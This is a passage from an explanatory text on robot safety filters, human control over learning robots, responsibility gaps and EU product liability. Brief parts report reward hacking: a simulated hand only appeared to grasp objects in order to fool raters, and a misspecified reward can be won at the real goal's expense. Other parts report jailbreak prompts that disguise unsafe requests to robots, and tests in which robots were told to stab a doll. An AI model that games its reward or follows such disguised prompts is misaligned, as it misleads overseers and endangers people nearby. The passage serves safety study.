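as small as possible while keeping dh/dt ≥ −αh and staying within the motors' limits. For most robots the motor commands enter dh/dt linearly, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve many times a second. The policy can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the calculation uses only its proposed command.

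A wrong friction coefficient is more dangerous than a wrong mass. If the box weighs 1 kg instead of the assumed 2 kg, the allowed force makes h shrink twice as fast as intended, but the force still falls towards zero along with h, so in principle the box stays on the table. If the filter uses a friction coefficient of 0.30 and the true value is 0.20, h drops by 1 cm for every 3 cm that the box slides, even after the arm has let go and the filter can no longer prevent a fall.

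### Handing over to a backup controller

Engineers can also design the system to leave proposed commands unchanged until the last safe moment, then switch to a simpler controller they trust. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this approach, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Sha later gave the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

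In each cycle, the program predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. It then predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over from there. If the backup could still prevent a failure, the robot carries out the proposed action. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

For the box, the backup controller stops pushing. In the same example, the box is moving at 0.8 m/s, 0.50 m from the edge, on a table where μ really is 0.15. The switch would allow the full 9.9 N for another 8 cm, until the box reached 1.11 m/s, and then the arm would stop pushing. The barrier function would reduce the force to 5.2 N immediately and keep adjusting it as h shrank. A larger α makes the barrier function intervene later and more abruptly, more like the switch.

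Which method is easier to build depends on the robot. For a machine with dozens of joints, it can be very hard to find a function h that always leaves the motors at least one safe command. A backup controller avoids that problem because the program only has to simulate the controller, but the backup must itself be safe. An arm can usually stop, whereas a humanoid that cuts power to its motors falls over, so its backup has to keep it balanced.

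Both methods take the robot's current state into account, unlike a fixed cap on a learned correction, which allows the same change in speed whether the box is 3 m or 3 cm from the edge.

### Filters built on learned models

The box needs only a short formula, but nobody has one for how a humanoid moves when a neural network controls its legs. In *SHIELD* (2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues recorded how a real Unitree G1 responded to walking commands and trained a residual to correct a simple model's predictions. The residual gives a range of possible errors instead of a single value, and a barrier filter uses that range to change the walking command near obstacles. The robot avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors using its own sensors, and the researchers didn't have to retrain its leg-control network.

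The guarantee in *SHIELD* is probabilistic, because a learned range of errors can't rule out every surprise. Small risks also add up. A filter with an independent 0.1% chance of failing in each cycle would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 cycles, which take less than two minutes at ten cycles a second. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover a whole period of work.

Some failures are hard to express as a distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), built a filter for failures such as spilling the contents of a bag. From camera images, they trained a world model f(z, u) that predicts latent states. People labelled images that showed a failure, and a classifier learned to give each state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative when something has gone wrong. The program then computed an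 approximate solution of

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(f(z, u))}

where the maximum is over all actions u. V is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. The robot can carry out a proposed action if V stays comfortably positive afterwards. Otherwise a learned backup policy takes over. On a real Franka arm, the filter prevented spills both when a learned policy was in charge and when a person was steering.

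This filter could learn to keep the box on the table without using a friction coefficient. But if all the recorded tables were rough, it might also approve a push at 1.33 m/s on a smooth one. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy treat a very uncertain prediction as a failure in itself, so the filter steers the robot away from situations that its training didn't cover. This helps if the smooth table looks unusual, but if it looks just like the rough ones, the predictions may be wrong even though their estimated uncertainty is low.

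The hardware trials show that filters with learned models can work on real robots in situations where engineers have no equations to use. The trials don't extend the mathematical proof to those robots, because the proof assumes a known bound on the model's error. For a network that processes camera images, such a bound normally comes from tests.

### Steering a policy around obstacles

A filter that changes commands as little as possible can leave an arm stuck. If the policy keeps proposing a straight line through an obstacle, the filter may stop the arm in front of the obstacle, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished. Guidance is meant to prevent this by influencing the policy while it is still generating the movement.

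Many recent policies use flow matching. The network starts with random numbers and turns them, in several small steps, into a short sequence of actions. At each step, guidance shifts the sequence towards ones that avoid obstacles. The network then continues from the changed sequence, so it can adapt the rest of the movement.

*Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* (2026) tested the idea on a simulated arm that picks up a cube and moves it to a target. The policy succeeded 99.8% of the time without obstacles, but only about 21% of the time with an obstacle in the way. Over 256 starting situations, ordinary guidance raised the success rate with an obstacle to 36%, and the best setting of the new method raised it to 81% without retraining the policy.

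*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) is closer to a barrier filter. It works with π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. At each step, the program uses the arm's geometry to calculate where the gripper would go. If the path comes too close to an obstacle on the program's list, the program finds the smallest correction that makes the whole path safe. The check covers only the gripper and the listed obstacles, so the arm's elbow could still hit something, and the gripper could hit an obstacle missing from the list.

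Engineers may also lack an exact description of what is safe. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) trains a safeguard using only yes-or-no answers about whether an action is feasible. The paper reports safer movement around obstacles with no loss of task performance. A yes-or-no answer is easier to obtain than a formula, but it doesn't show how close an action came to being unsafe.

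*OmniGuide* (2026) applied guidance on a real robot, again with π0.5. The collision tests included a fixed barrier, an obstacle that appeared suddenly and a person blocking the way. A pretrained network reconstructed the shape of the scene from camera images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, matched the instruction to objects in the scene. The obstacle map therefore came from learned models. If the reconstruction misses a glass door, for instance, the guidance can't steer the robot away from it.

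### What Google measured in Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind's latest robot model also uses guidance that reviews the robot's reasoning as it acts, so that the robot can avoid hazards, according to Infobae. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, said the robot can change its path in real time, including when people are nearby.

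In the company's own evaluations, safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. These figures presumably count attempts in which the robot finished the job without doing anything unsafe, so a gain could come from fewer dangerous movements or from more finished jobs. The press reports give no starting rate, so a 33% increase could mean a rise from 60% to 80% or from 30% to 40%.

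The reported figures are test results and don't prove that the robot is safe. A proof would need a defined safe set, a model of how the robot and the people around it move, and a limit on how wrong that model can be. The test results may still be more relevant to a kitchen or a factory than a proof about a box on a table, because the task tested was much more complicated. But they don't establish an upper limit on how badly a single attempt can go.

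UA.News reports that the model runs on cloud servers, which adds latency. Gao and colleagues point out that the surroundings keep changing while a robot senses and computes, so a target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 30 cm in a fifth of a second. Any limit that has to prevent a collision at that distance should run on the robot itself.

Google combines guidance with other safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. It says the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 was designed to stop work when a person enters its area, but that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Multiple safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If the stopping rule and the guidance depend on the same camera, a dirty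 lens could disable both.

### Limits written in words

A barrier function can keep a robot's hand away from a person, but it is hard to write one for "don't put a flammable can on a hot stove". The robot could break that rule while moving slowly and touching no one. Such rules depend on what objects are and how people use them, so engineers have begun to write them in ordinary language.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such rules automatically, as a "constitution" of written principles that a language model uses to steer the robot's behaviour. To test it, they built the ASIMOV benchmark from real scenes and hospital injury reports, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The best result was 84.3% agreement with the benchmark's safety judgements.

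People may also try to persuade a robot to do something dangerous. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of 1,500 prompts that disguise unsafe requests. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News reports 98.8% for Argon and 73.5% for ER 2. The two reports may refer to different parts of the test. Both show a large improvement, but at 98.8%, 18 of the prompts would still work, and anyone who finds one can use it repeatedly.

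Știrile ProTV also describes earlier tests by a group called Robocurve. In one, researchers placed a baby doll next to a baguette and told a robot to stab the object that was not the bread. Robots exceeded the group's accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. The figures don't apply directly to Google's new model, but they suggest that clear written rules are of little use if a robot can't recognise what is in front of it.

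A limit in the motor controller can work without object recognition. If the hand can never move faster than 0.94 m/s, it can't push the box off the table from the usual release point, whatever the instruction or the camera image, as long as the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.15. However, a fixed limit also prevents faster pushes when the edge is 3 m away and they would be harmless. Safety standards and laws also impose some limits on movement.

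## Arguments about who controls a robot that learns

An engineer who limits the speed of a robot's hand to 0.94 m/s may not know how the policy chooses its pushes. She knows that the box will stay on the table as long as the coefficient of friction, μ, is at least 0.15, but she doesn't know where it will stop. Whether she controls the robot depends on what "control" means, and people who disagree about learning machines often use the word in different senses.

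### Four senses of control

Feedback control is something a machine does, and a robot can do it perfectly while holding the box to the wrong speed.

Control over behaviour is something people have. It has four parts:

- **Causing:** the person's action or decision contributed to what the robot did.
- **Foreseeing:** the person could have predicted it.
- **Stopping or changing:** the person could have interrupted it, or can make the robot behave differently next time.
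- **Answering:** other people can reasonably expect the person to explain what happened, put it right or accept blame.

Causing an outcome, being able to predict it, being able to stop it and having to answer for it often go together, but they can also fall to different people. A contractor who polishes the warehouse floor helps to cause the box to overshoot, but can't foresee this if nobody has mentioned the robot. An engineer who has measured the polished floor can predict where the box will end up, but she can't stop it once the arm has let go, because the emergency button acts only on the arm. A visitor standing next to that button can halt a push without knowing anything about the robot. The warehouse manager may have to answer for the damage even though she was on holiday.

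In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) uses an imaginary car factory to distinguish causing an outcome from foreseeing it. A person presses a button and robots build a car. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts, and the finished car differs from the design. The car would not exist if the person had not pressed the button, but the person could not have foreseen the change. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold that person entirely responsible. He also denies that the robots decided anything, since they only ran a program that allowed for such adjustments. The example leaves out the people who wrote the program. They chose to let the robots improvise instead of halting, and had a much better chance than the person at the button of foreseeing cars that differed from the design.

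Stopping a robot matters most when nobody can undo what it is about to do. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a resident who tells a household robot to keep the house tidy. The robot passes the job to other robots, which prepare to throw away expired items. Haklidir proposes software that classifies each action by how reversible it is. It would let a robot move a cup, but would halt the disposal and ask the resident first, so she could prevent an outcome she had not foreseen.

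Under most theories of moral responsibility, whether someone is answerable for an outcome depends on the other senses of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists a causal connection to the outcome and knowledge of the possible consequences among the usual conditions. Much of the dispute about learning machines is over whether anyone still meets these conditions.

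### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The dispute is older than learning robots. Turing (1950) discussed the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, which he traced to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer in the 1840s. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, programmers try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step, but Turing said that even this takes a struggle. He added that most programs people could put into a machine would make it do something they couldn't make sense of.

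Turing also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. The comparison suits a modern robot, whose learning algorithm stays the same while its network's weights change. An engineer can therefore know the whole algorithm without knowing what the robot will do.

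A machine that doesn't learn can still be unpredictable. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they hadn't tried. Someone who had the program could have worked out the answer by following its steps. How well people can predict a machine therefore depends on what they can inspect, as well as on how the machine got its rules.

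The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a kind of program that played checkers (draughts) and reviewed past games to adjust how much weight it gave to various features of the board. The programmers had chosen these features but not the tactics that resulted. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener concluded that the makers of these machines do not have completely effective control over them.

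Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he also argued that they may not manage it until long after the machine has finished its task. He compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over for lack of feedback about the position of the limbs. Similarly, a stop button is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. On the slippery floor, a box released at 1.0 m/s passes the mark after about 0.2 seconds, which is roughly how long a person takes to react.

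Wiener argued that if people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure they have given the machine the purpose they really want. A program that runs a bottle factory for maximum output could bankrupt the owner with unsold bottles. He also expected armies to train machines in war games, since real wars provide too little experience to learn from. If the rules for winning the game, like a bad reward in a simulator, differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

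Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He held to this view in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel 1981), where he called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. In a draft of those comments, he accused people who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

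Both men could be right, because they were mostly talking about different senses of control. Samuel's claim is about causes and where a machine's goals come from. Wiener's is about whether people can foresee what it will do and stop it in time. The robot arm that learned to nudge blocks into place illustrates both. Its engineers specified the reward, and nudging earned more of it, so Samuel could call the nudging a subsidiary intention of theirs. But nobody programmed the nudging, and someone who read the reward specification might not have expected it.

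Samuel's account works less well for the simulated hand that moved in front of the camera and only seemed to grasp the object. People caused this behaviour by approving misleading clips, but they didn't intend it. Samuel would presumably have called this a human failing, but causing the behaviour isn't enough to make people responsible for it. Holding them responsible also requires showing that they could have known better.

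### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias doubted that anyone could. He had been a programmer before he took up the ethics of robots, according to The Irish Times (2023). In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, started from the traditional view that the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. His argument against applying this to learning machines has three premises, though he leaves the last one largely implicit:

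1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must be able to know the relevant facts and to act differently in the light of them.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the actions of machines that learn.
3. When such an action causes harm, it would still be fitting to hold someone responsible.

Somebody ought to answer for the resulting harm, but it would be unfair to hold any particular person responsible. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. His conclusion covered the law as well as morality, but a law can make someone pay damages without settling whether that person deserves blame. The third premise makes the situation a gap rather than just bad luck, since few people think that anyone should answer for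 a lightning strike, which nobody controls either.

In a passage that Johnson (2015) quotes, Matthias is writing only about machines whose rules are not fixed in production and can change during operation. Many of today's robots don't fit this description, because engineers train the network, test it and then leave its weights unchanged. The maker of such a robot can at least test the same network that the customer will use, but a robot that keeps learning in use may later act differently from how it did in testing.

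### Answering without having been in control

In ordinary moral judgement, a person can be responsible for harm without having control at the moment it happens. A driver who falls asleep cannot prevent the crash, but people blame him for setting out tired, provided he could foresee the danger then.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, go further and drop the requirement of fault. They defend "strict moral answerability" for people who put AI agents to work. Such a person owes others an account of what the agent did, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The duty applies only to people in that role, which seems sensible, since otherwise everyone who had ever affected a robot might owe an explanation. The paper's example is an AI secretary that handles a professor's email, but its reasoning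 would apply equally to a warehouse that runs a robot.

This only partly weakens Matthias's first premise. A manager who explains why she relied on the robot has answered for it, but that does not make her blameworthy. Blame still seems to require that she could have known about the danger and acted on it.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that AI might undermine. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) list them as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A gap in one could occur without a gap in another. After a warehouse accident, for example, the robot's maker might meet the demand for public accountability by publishing a full report, even though nobody was culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise both the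 fatalists, who consider the problem intractable, and those who expect a single new technique or law to solve it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga credit Daniel Tigard with the idea of "corrective responsibility", which focuses on putting things right after a harm rather than on assigning blame for it. On such a view, the warehouse could have a duty to measure the floor again and retrain the robot even if it had not foreseen the accident. This is a good answer to the fear that nothing will happen after a robot does harm, but it is less help to an injured worker who wants to know whether somebody wronged her.

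Some philosophers even see an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. In the case of the box, they could point to the engineer who chose the friction range, the firm that sold the robot and the manager who ordered the polishing. But listing everyone who could have helped prevent the accident doesn't establish what each of them could reasonably have known.

### How much control is enough

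Matthias's second premise depends heavily on prediction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask instead what kind of control would avoid unreasonable risks and leave someone to turn to when things go wrong. One of their cases is a fatal 2016 crash in which a car driving itself mistook a white truck for part of the sky. They set two conditions for meaningful human control.

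The first is "tracking", which requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Baum and colleagues explain this in terms of what would happen if the reasons changed. A robot that meets the requirement would push differently if the customer moved the mark, and would wait if a child walked in front of the box. It can pass this test even if nobody can predict its exact release speed.

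The other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the machine to understand what it can do and to be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. The engineer who knows that the robot has practised only on rough floors could meet this condition if she also has a say in where it works.

To address which reasons should count, Baum and colleagues use a distinction by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio between proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, and distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to serve its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a robot that stops every box on the mark serves the proximal reason for each push. But if the customer mainly wants the glasses inside to arrive unbroken, a hard push to the right place doesn't serve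 that distal reason.

Tracking doesn't require exact prediction, but a claim of tracking still needs evidence. Nobody can test how a network responds to every reason in every situation. A robot that waited for a child in 500 tests might not recognise a child in a raincoat. An engineer who claims that her robot tracks people's reasons is therefore still predicting something, though something more general than where the next box will stop.

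A different weakness of tracing is that knowledge is often divided. The maker knows how it trained the network, and the warehouse knows that the floor is new. Unless they talk, perhaps nobody knows both that the robot needs a rough floor and that it no longer has one. This can also happen with a hand-written program, but learning makes it more likely when the important assumption is hidden in the training data instead of written in a manual.

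Managers face a similar problem with people, and they usually set goals and limits beforehand and review the results instead of trying to predict each action. Baum and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents. They draw on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the outcome. Because attention drifts, monitoring is the hardest part to do well for long, so Baum and colleagues put more weight on what happens before and after the machine acts. They want the person in charge to write down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must ask for help. A supervisor can't rely on an AI agent to know what goes unsaid, or on asking it whether it has understood, as a manager can with an employee.

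The plan can break down at four points, which the paper calls failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the box example, the manager might forget to say that boxes mustn't fall off the table. She might say so, but the engineer might translate it into a safety filter with the wrong friction coefficient. The robot might ignore a correct limit. Or it might send boxes a little closer to the edge each week while nobody reads the log. Responsibility falls on different people in each case, and the robot's learned behaviour is clearly the problem only when the robot ignores a correct limit.

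Automation can also take away control that people did not notice they had. Van de Poel and Sand describe a "paradox of control" in *Responsibility beyond Control*: societies use technology to gain control over their surroundings, but technological development has also added risks that they can hardly control. A warehouse that bought a robot to get the same push every time would lose the worker who would have seen the shine on the floor and pushed more gently.

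Matthias's second premise is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can foresee enough about a learning robot. With a cap on hand speed and a known range of friction, the engineer can calculate the farthest a box could slide, whatever the network has learned. The premise is more plausible for a robot that keeps learning after its last test and has no such limits, or for harms that no limit covers, such as the glasses breaking even though the box stays on the table.

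### Whether anyone deserves the blame

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. One of their objections is that the idea is incoherent, because if nobody meets the conditions for blame, then blaming someone isn't fitting and no blame is missing. On their view, a harm that an autonomous machine causes may be blameless. If it isn't, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed the risk are indirectly to blame.

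The objection succeeds against the argument as stated, provided "responsible" means the same thing in all three premises. If responsibility requires control and nobody had control, it cannot be fitting to hold anyone responsible. A defender of the gap can avoid the contradiction by weakening the third premise to the claim that the victim has good reason to want someone to blame.

There is some truth in that. Philosophers use the term "reactive attitudes" for the ways people respond to one another's actions, such as resentment and gratitude. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of harm for which nobody is justifiably responsible, and gives these attitudes an important role. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that their significance is one of the main questions still in dispute, and that philosophers were debating it long before they debated AI. A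 worker whose foot the box has crushed may understandably resent the warehouse, but that doesn't show that anyone deserves her resentment. Her demand for an explanation is reasonable whether or not anyone does, so answerability seems a better basis for the third premise than blame.

Peter Königs doubts that a gap would matter much. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, deflationists such as Königs hold that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Calderonio lists both Königs and Tigard among those who deny that the gap exists, which is a different claim from saying that it would be harmless. Whether institutions can absorb the uncertainty depends on the harm. An insurer can replace a broken box of glasses without anyone deciding whose fault it was, but after a death, relatives often want more than money. Haklidir cites John Danaher's view that gaps are sometimes even desirable,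 because they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices.

Tibebu and Shemtaga present the conflict as a theorem about groups of people and AI agents. They set four requirements for assigning responsibility to individuals:

- Nobody is responsible without having contributed to the outcome.
- Nobody's responsibility exceeds what they could predict.
- At least one member of the group has more than trivial responsibility for each kind of outcome.
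- The shares add up to the whole.

They prove that no assignment of responsibility meets all four conditions once the AI agents in their model are autonomous enough and the people and agents influence one another in a loop. A simplified example shows the tension, though not the proof. If the maker could foresee 30% of what led to an accident and the owner another 40%, and each is responsible only for what they could foresee, neither is responsible for the remaining 30%.

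The theorem is persuasive only to those who accept its requirements, and critics of the gap would reject different ones. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp accept that nobody is to blame for some harms, so they don't need the shares to add up. Baum and colleagues allow that people can answer for more than they could predict. The researchers tested the theorem on 3,000 artificial groups, and the results support the mathematics but can't establish that real warehouses resemble the model.

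Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) reject responsibility gaps and propose control gaps instead. In *Artificial agents*, they define a control gap as a difference between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it should have or imitate. A robot that can throw a box across a room but can't recognise a person in the way has such a gap, even if it has never hurt anyone. They list four ways to close a control gap: making artificial agents into moral agents, meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control. Only the last three are realistic for a present-day robot. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) revises the concept of a responsibility gap along similar lines, splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

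Looking for control gaps has the advantage that engineers can do it before an accident. It also draws attention to whether the risk was acceptable, which matters to everyone who works near the robot. But it doesn't establish who owes the worker with the crushed foot an explanation, so it can't entirely replace the older question.

### Three robots and a glass cabinet

A thought experiment helps isolate the effect of learning. Three robots push boxes in three identical shops. Each robot releases its box at 1.0 m/s, and the box slides 0.17 m and stops on a mark 3 cm in front of a glass cabinet. One weekend, each owner has the floor polished, which lowers the coefficient of friction μ from 0.30 to 0.20. On Monday, each robot pushes as before, and its box hits the cabinet at 0.46 m/s and breaks it.

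The robots would respond in the same way to anything their sensors could detect. They differ only in how they came to behave as they do:

- An engineer programmed Robot A by hand, using the slide formula with μ = 0.30.
- A company trained Robot B's neural network in a simulator with μ = 0.30.
- The owner taught Robot C by guiding its arm until the boxes stopped on the mark.

In every shop, the polishing and the robot's fixed speed together caused the damage. The engineer could have foreseen it for Robot A by putting a friction coefficient of 0.20 into the formula. The company couldn't have predicted the damage by reading Robot B's weights, but it could have set the simulated floor's friction coefficient to 0.20 and watched the box slide 0.255 m. Robot C's owner could have tried one push before moving the cabinet back. She knew about the polish and had watched every lesson, but may not have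 realised that the lessons depended on the floor.

All three robots have the same emergency button, which is useless after the release. To change the next push, Robot A's engineer has to edit one number, Robot B's company has to retrain the network, and Robot C's owner can guide the arm a few more times without calling anyone. In this respect, the owner of a robot that learns has more control than the owner of one that somebody else programmed.

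Matthias's argument doesn't clearly apply to Robot B, because its behaviour was fixed and a simple test would have revealed the problem. Robot C is closer to the machines he described, because its maker could not have predicted what the owner would teach it. But the owner, like Turing's teacher, could predict a good deal of its behaviour, so it doesn't follow that nobody had enough control. Samuel could say that all three robots' pushes carried out human intentions, although in Robot C's case these were the owner's and not a programmer's.

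The tracking test doesn't separate the robots, since they all respond equally well to a moved mark and equally badly to a polished floor. Tracing can separate them. If Robot A's manual includes the line "assumes a friction coefficient of 0.30", its owner has a warning that Robot C's owner lacks, unless the maker has told her to repeat the lessons when the floor changes. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's concern with risk applies equally to all three robots, because the danger to the cabinet was the same. Baum and colleagues would presumably ask each owner to answer for having put the robot to work, whoever was at fault.

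In this case, blame depends less on whether the robot learned than on who knew about the polish and who had reason to think it mattered. The result changes if the mistake is stranger. Suppose all three robots push at 3 m/s whenever the box has blue tape on it. Somebody must have written the instruction that causes this in Robot A's program, and another engineer could find it. Robots B and C might have learned to do this through a quirk of training, without anyone choosing it or having a reason to test blue tape. Matthias's second premise is most convincing in cases like this. But a cap on hand speed would have prevented the fast push in all three robots, and somebody could have installed one without knowing about the tape.

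### Control under each division of work

The ways of combining engineered and learned parts leave people with different means of control:

| Learned part | What people still decide | What they can foresee | How they can change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters | The equation and the permitted range | The results across the whole range | Edit the number or narrow the range |
| Residual | The engineered part and any cap | A band around the engineered command, if there is a cap | Lower the cap or switch the residual off |
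| Learned operators | Usually the predicates and the available actions | Likely plans, if people can read the predicates | Correct an operator or forbid a result |
| Simulator-trained policy | The reward and the simulated physics | What tests reveal | Retrain it or filter its commands |
| Learned world model | The data, the goal and the possible commands | Its predictions, where the data cover the situation | Change the goal, add data or filter commands |

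Fitting parameters mostly changes the form of the designer's control. She no longer chooses the friction coefficient, but she chooses the equation and the coefficient's range, and can work out the consequences in advance. But foresight alone isn't enough. In the X-15 accident, the people who could foresee the danger were not in the cockpit, and the pilot, who could have switched off the adaptive controller, was busy with a failing aircraft.

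A designer who adds a residual keeps similar control if she caps it. Without a cap, she has less control over the command, although she may still believe she is in charge because her equation is still in the program. Switching off the residual restores a familiar controller, but it also brings back the errors the residual was meant to correct.

An engineer has more control over a robot's learned operators when people supplied the predicates, because she can read its rule for pushing, notice that it ignores weight and correct it. If a network invents the predicates, the robot might plan just as well, but she loses a way of telling it what not to do.

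When a policy is trained in a simulator, the designer exerts much of her influence earlier, by choosing the reward and the range of floors. These choices can shape the behaviour as strongly as code would. She can still predict the behaviour from trials instead of from reading the program, as long as the trials resemble the job. An engineer who had seen FetchMan's two failed variants only in simulation would have been badly wrong about both. Policies that adapt to the ground from recent sensor readings are a little harder to predict, because their next action also depends on what has just happened to the robot.

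Designers know less about why a robot expects a particular result when its world model is learned. The model has no friction coefficient to compare with a handbook, and nobody can watch a million hours of training video. But a planner that uses such a model produces a forecast of each action, which a supervisor or another program can check before the robot moves. If the forecast shows a box hitting a cabinet, for example, someone can stop the push. The forecast can also be wrong. A model that has learned only from rough floors will show the box stopping safely even when the floor is smooth enough for it to slide into the cabinet, and the supervisor may trust the robot more than she should.

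Who should answer for a robot's behaviour depends on more than the technique used to control it. Samuel knew his program, its rules and the game it played, so he could speak of "the programmer" as one person. A warehouse robot may combine one firm's simulator, another firm's network and a worker's lessons, and it may run on a floor that a contractor has just polished. Each party may know something the others need. Someone can meet the tracing condition only if that knowledge reaches them. Sometimes a simple rule is enough, such as requiring anyone who polishes the floor to tell the person in charge of the robot first.

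## How law divides control among makers, suppliers and users

A contractor who polishes a warehouse floor changes where a robot's boxes stop, but not how the robot behaves. Other parties can change its behaviour, some of them from another country and years after the sale. European product law makes some of them liable for the results, and new versions of its two main texts take effect in December 2026 and January 2027.

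### Who can change a robot after the sale

| Party | What it can change after the sale | In the box example |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The network's weights, through an update or on its own servers | Makes every push a little faster |
| Simulator supplier | Nothing directly, until somebody retrains the robot | Corrects how virtual boxes slide |
| Robot maker | The software on the robot, including its safety filter | Lowers the cap on hand speed |
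| Integrator, the firm that installs the robot | The layout, guards, sensors and settings | Moves the release point or a fence |
| Operator, the business that runs the robot | The jobs, the surroundings and often the timing of updates | Asks for heavier boxes |
| Person who demonstrates tasks | The movements the robot learns | Teaches a harder push |

One firm can have several of these roles. A warehouse company that installs and teaches its own robot is the integrator, operator and demonstrator.

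When a model runs on its supplier's servers, as Gemini Robotics 2.5 does, the supplier can correct a dangerous fault in every robot that uses it on the same day, or introduce one. A warehouse may be able to postpone an update to software on the robot itself, but it can't keep an old version of the model running on the supplier's servers unless its contract allows this. An update may therefore make the warehouse's tests out of date within days of running them.

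### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the Product Liability Directive, lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so a robot sold in 2025 remains under the 1985 rules.

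The new directive counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* cites recital 13, which treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. The recital applies whether the software is on a device or in the cloud, so a supplier can't avoid liability by hosting its model on its own servers.

A robot's maker is liable for the whole robot, including parts from other firms. The supplier of a defective part is also liable if the part went into the robot under the maker's control, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. Some digital services count as parts too. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* gives an example from the original proposal, the continuous supply of traffic data that a navigation system needs. A service that sends a robot data on how slippery each aisle is would be similar.

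The simulator's supplier is harder to classify. The simulator shaped the policy but is not part of the robot, so it is probably not a component. An injured worker could argue that the simulator was itself a defective product, but she would have little reason to when she can claim compensation from the robot's maker.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its robot is still liable for the robot. It also excludes damage to property used only for work, so the shopkeeper whose robot broke a glass cabinet would need another legal basis for a claim, such as her contract with the seller.

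### What "the manufacturer's control" means

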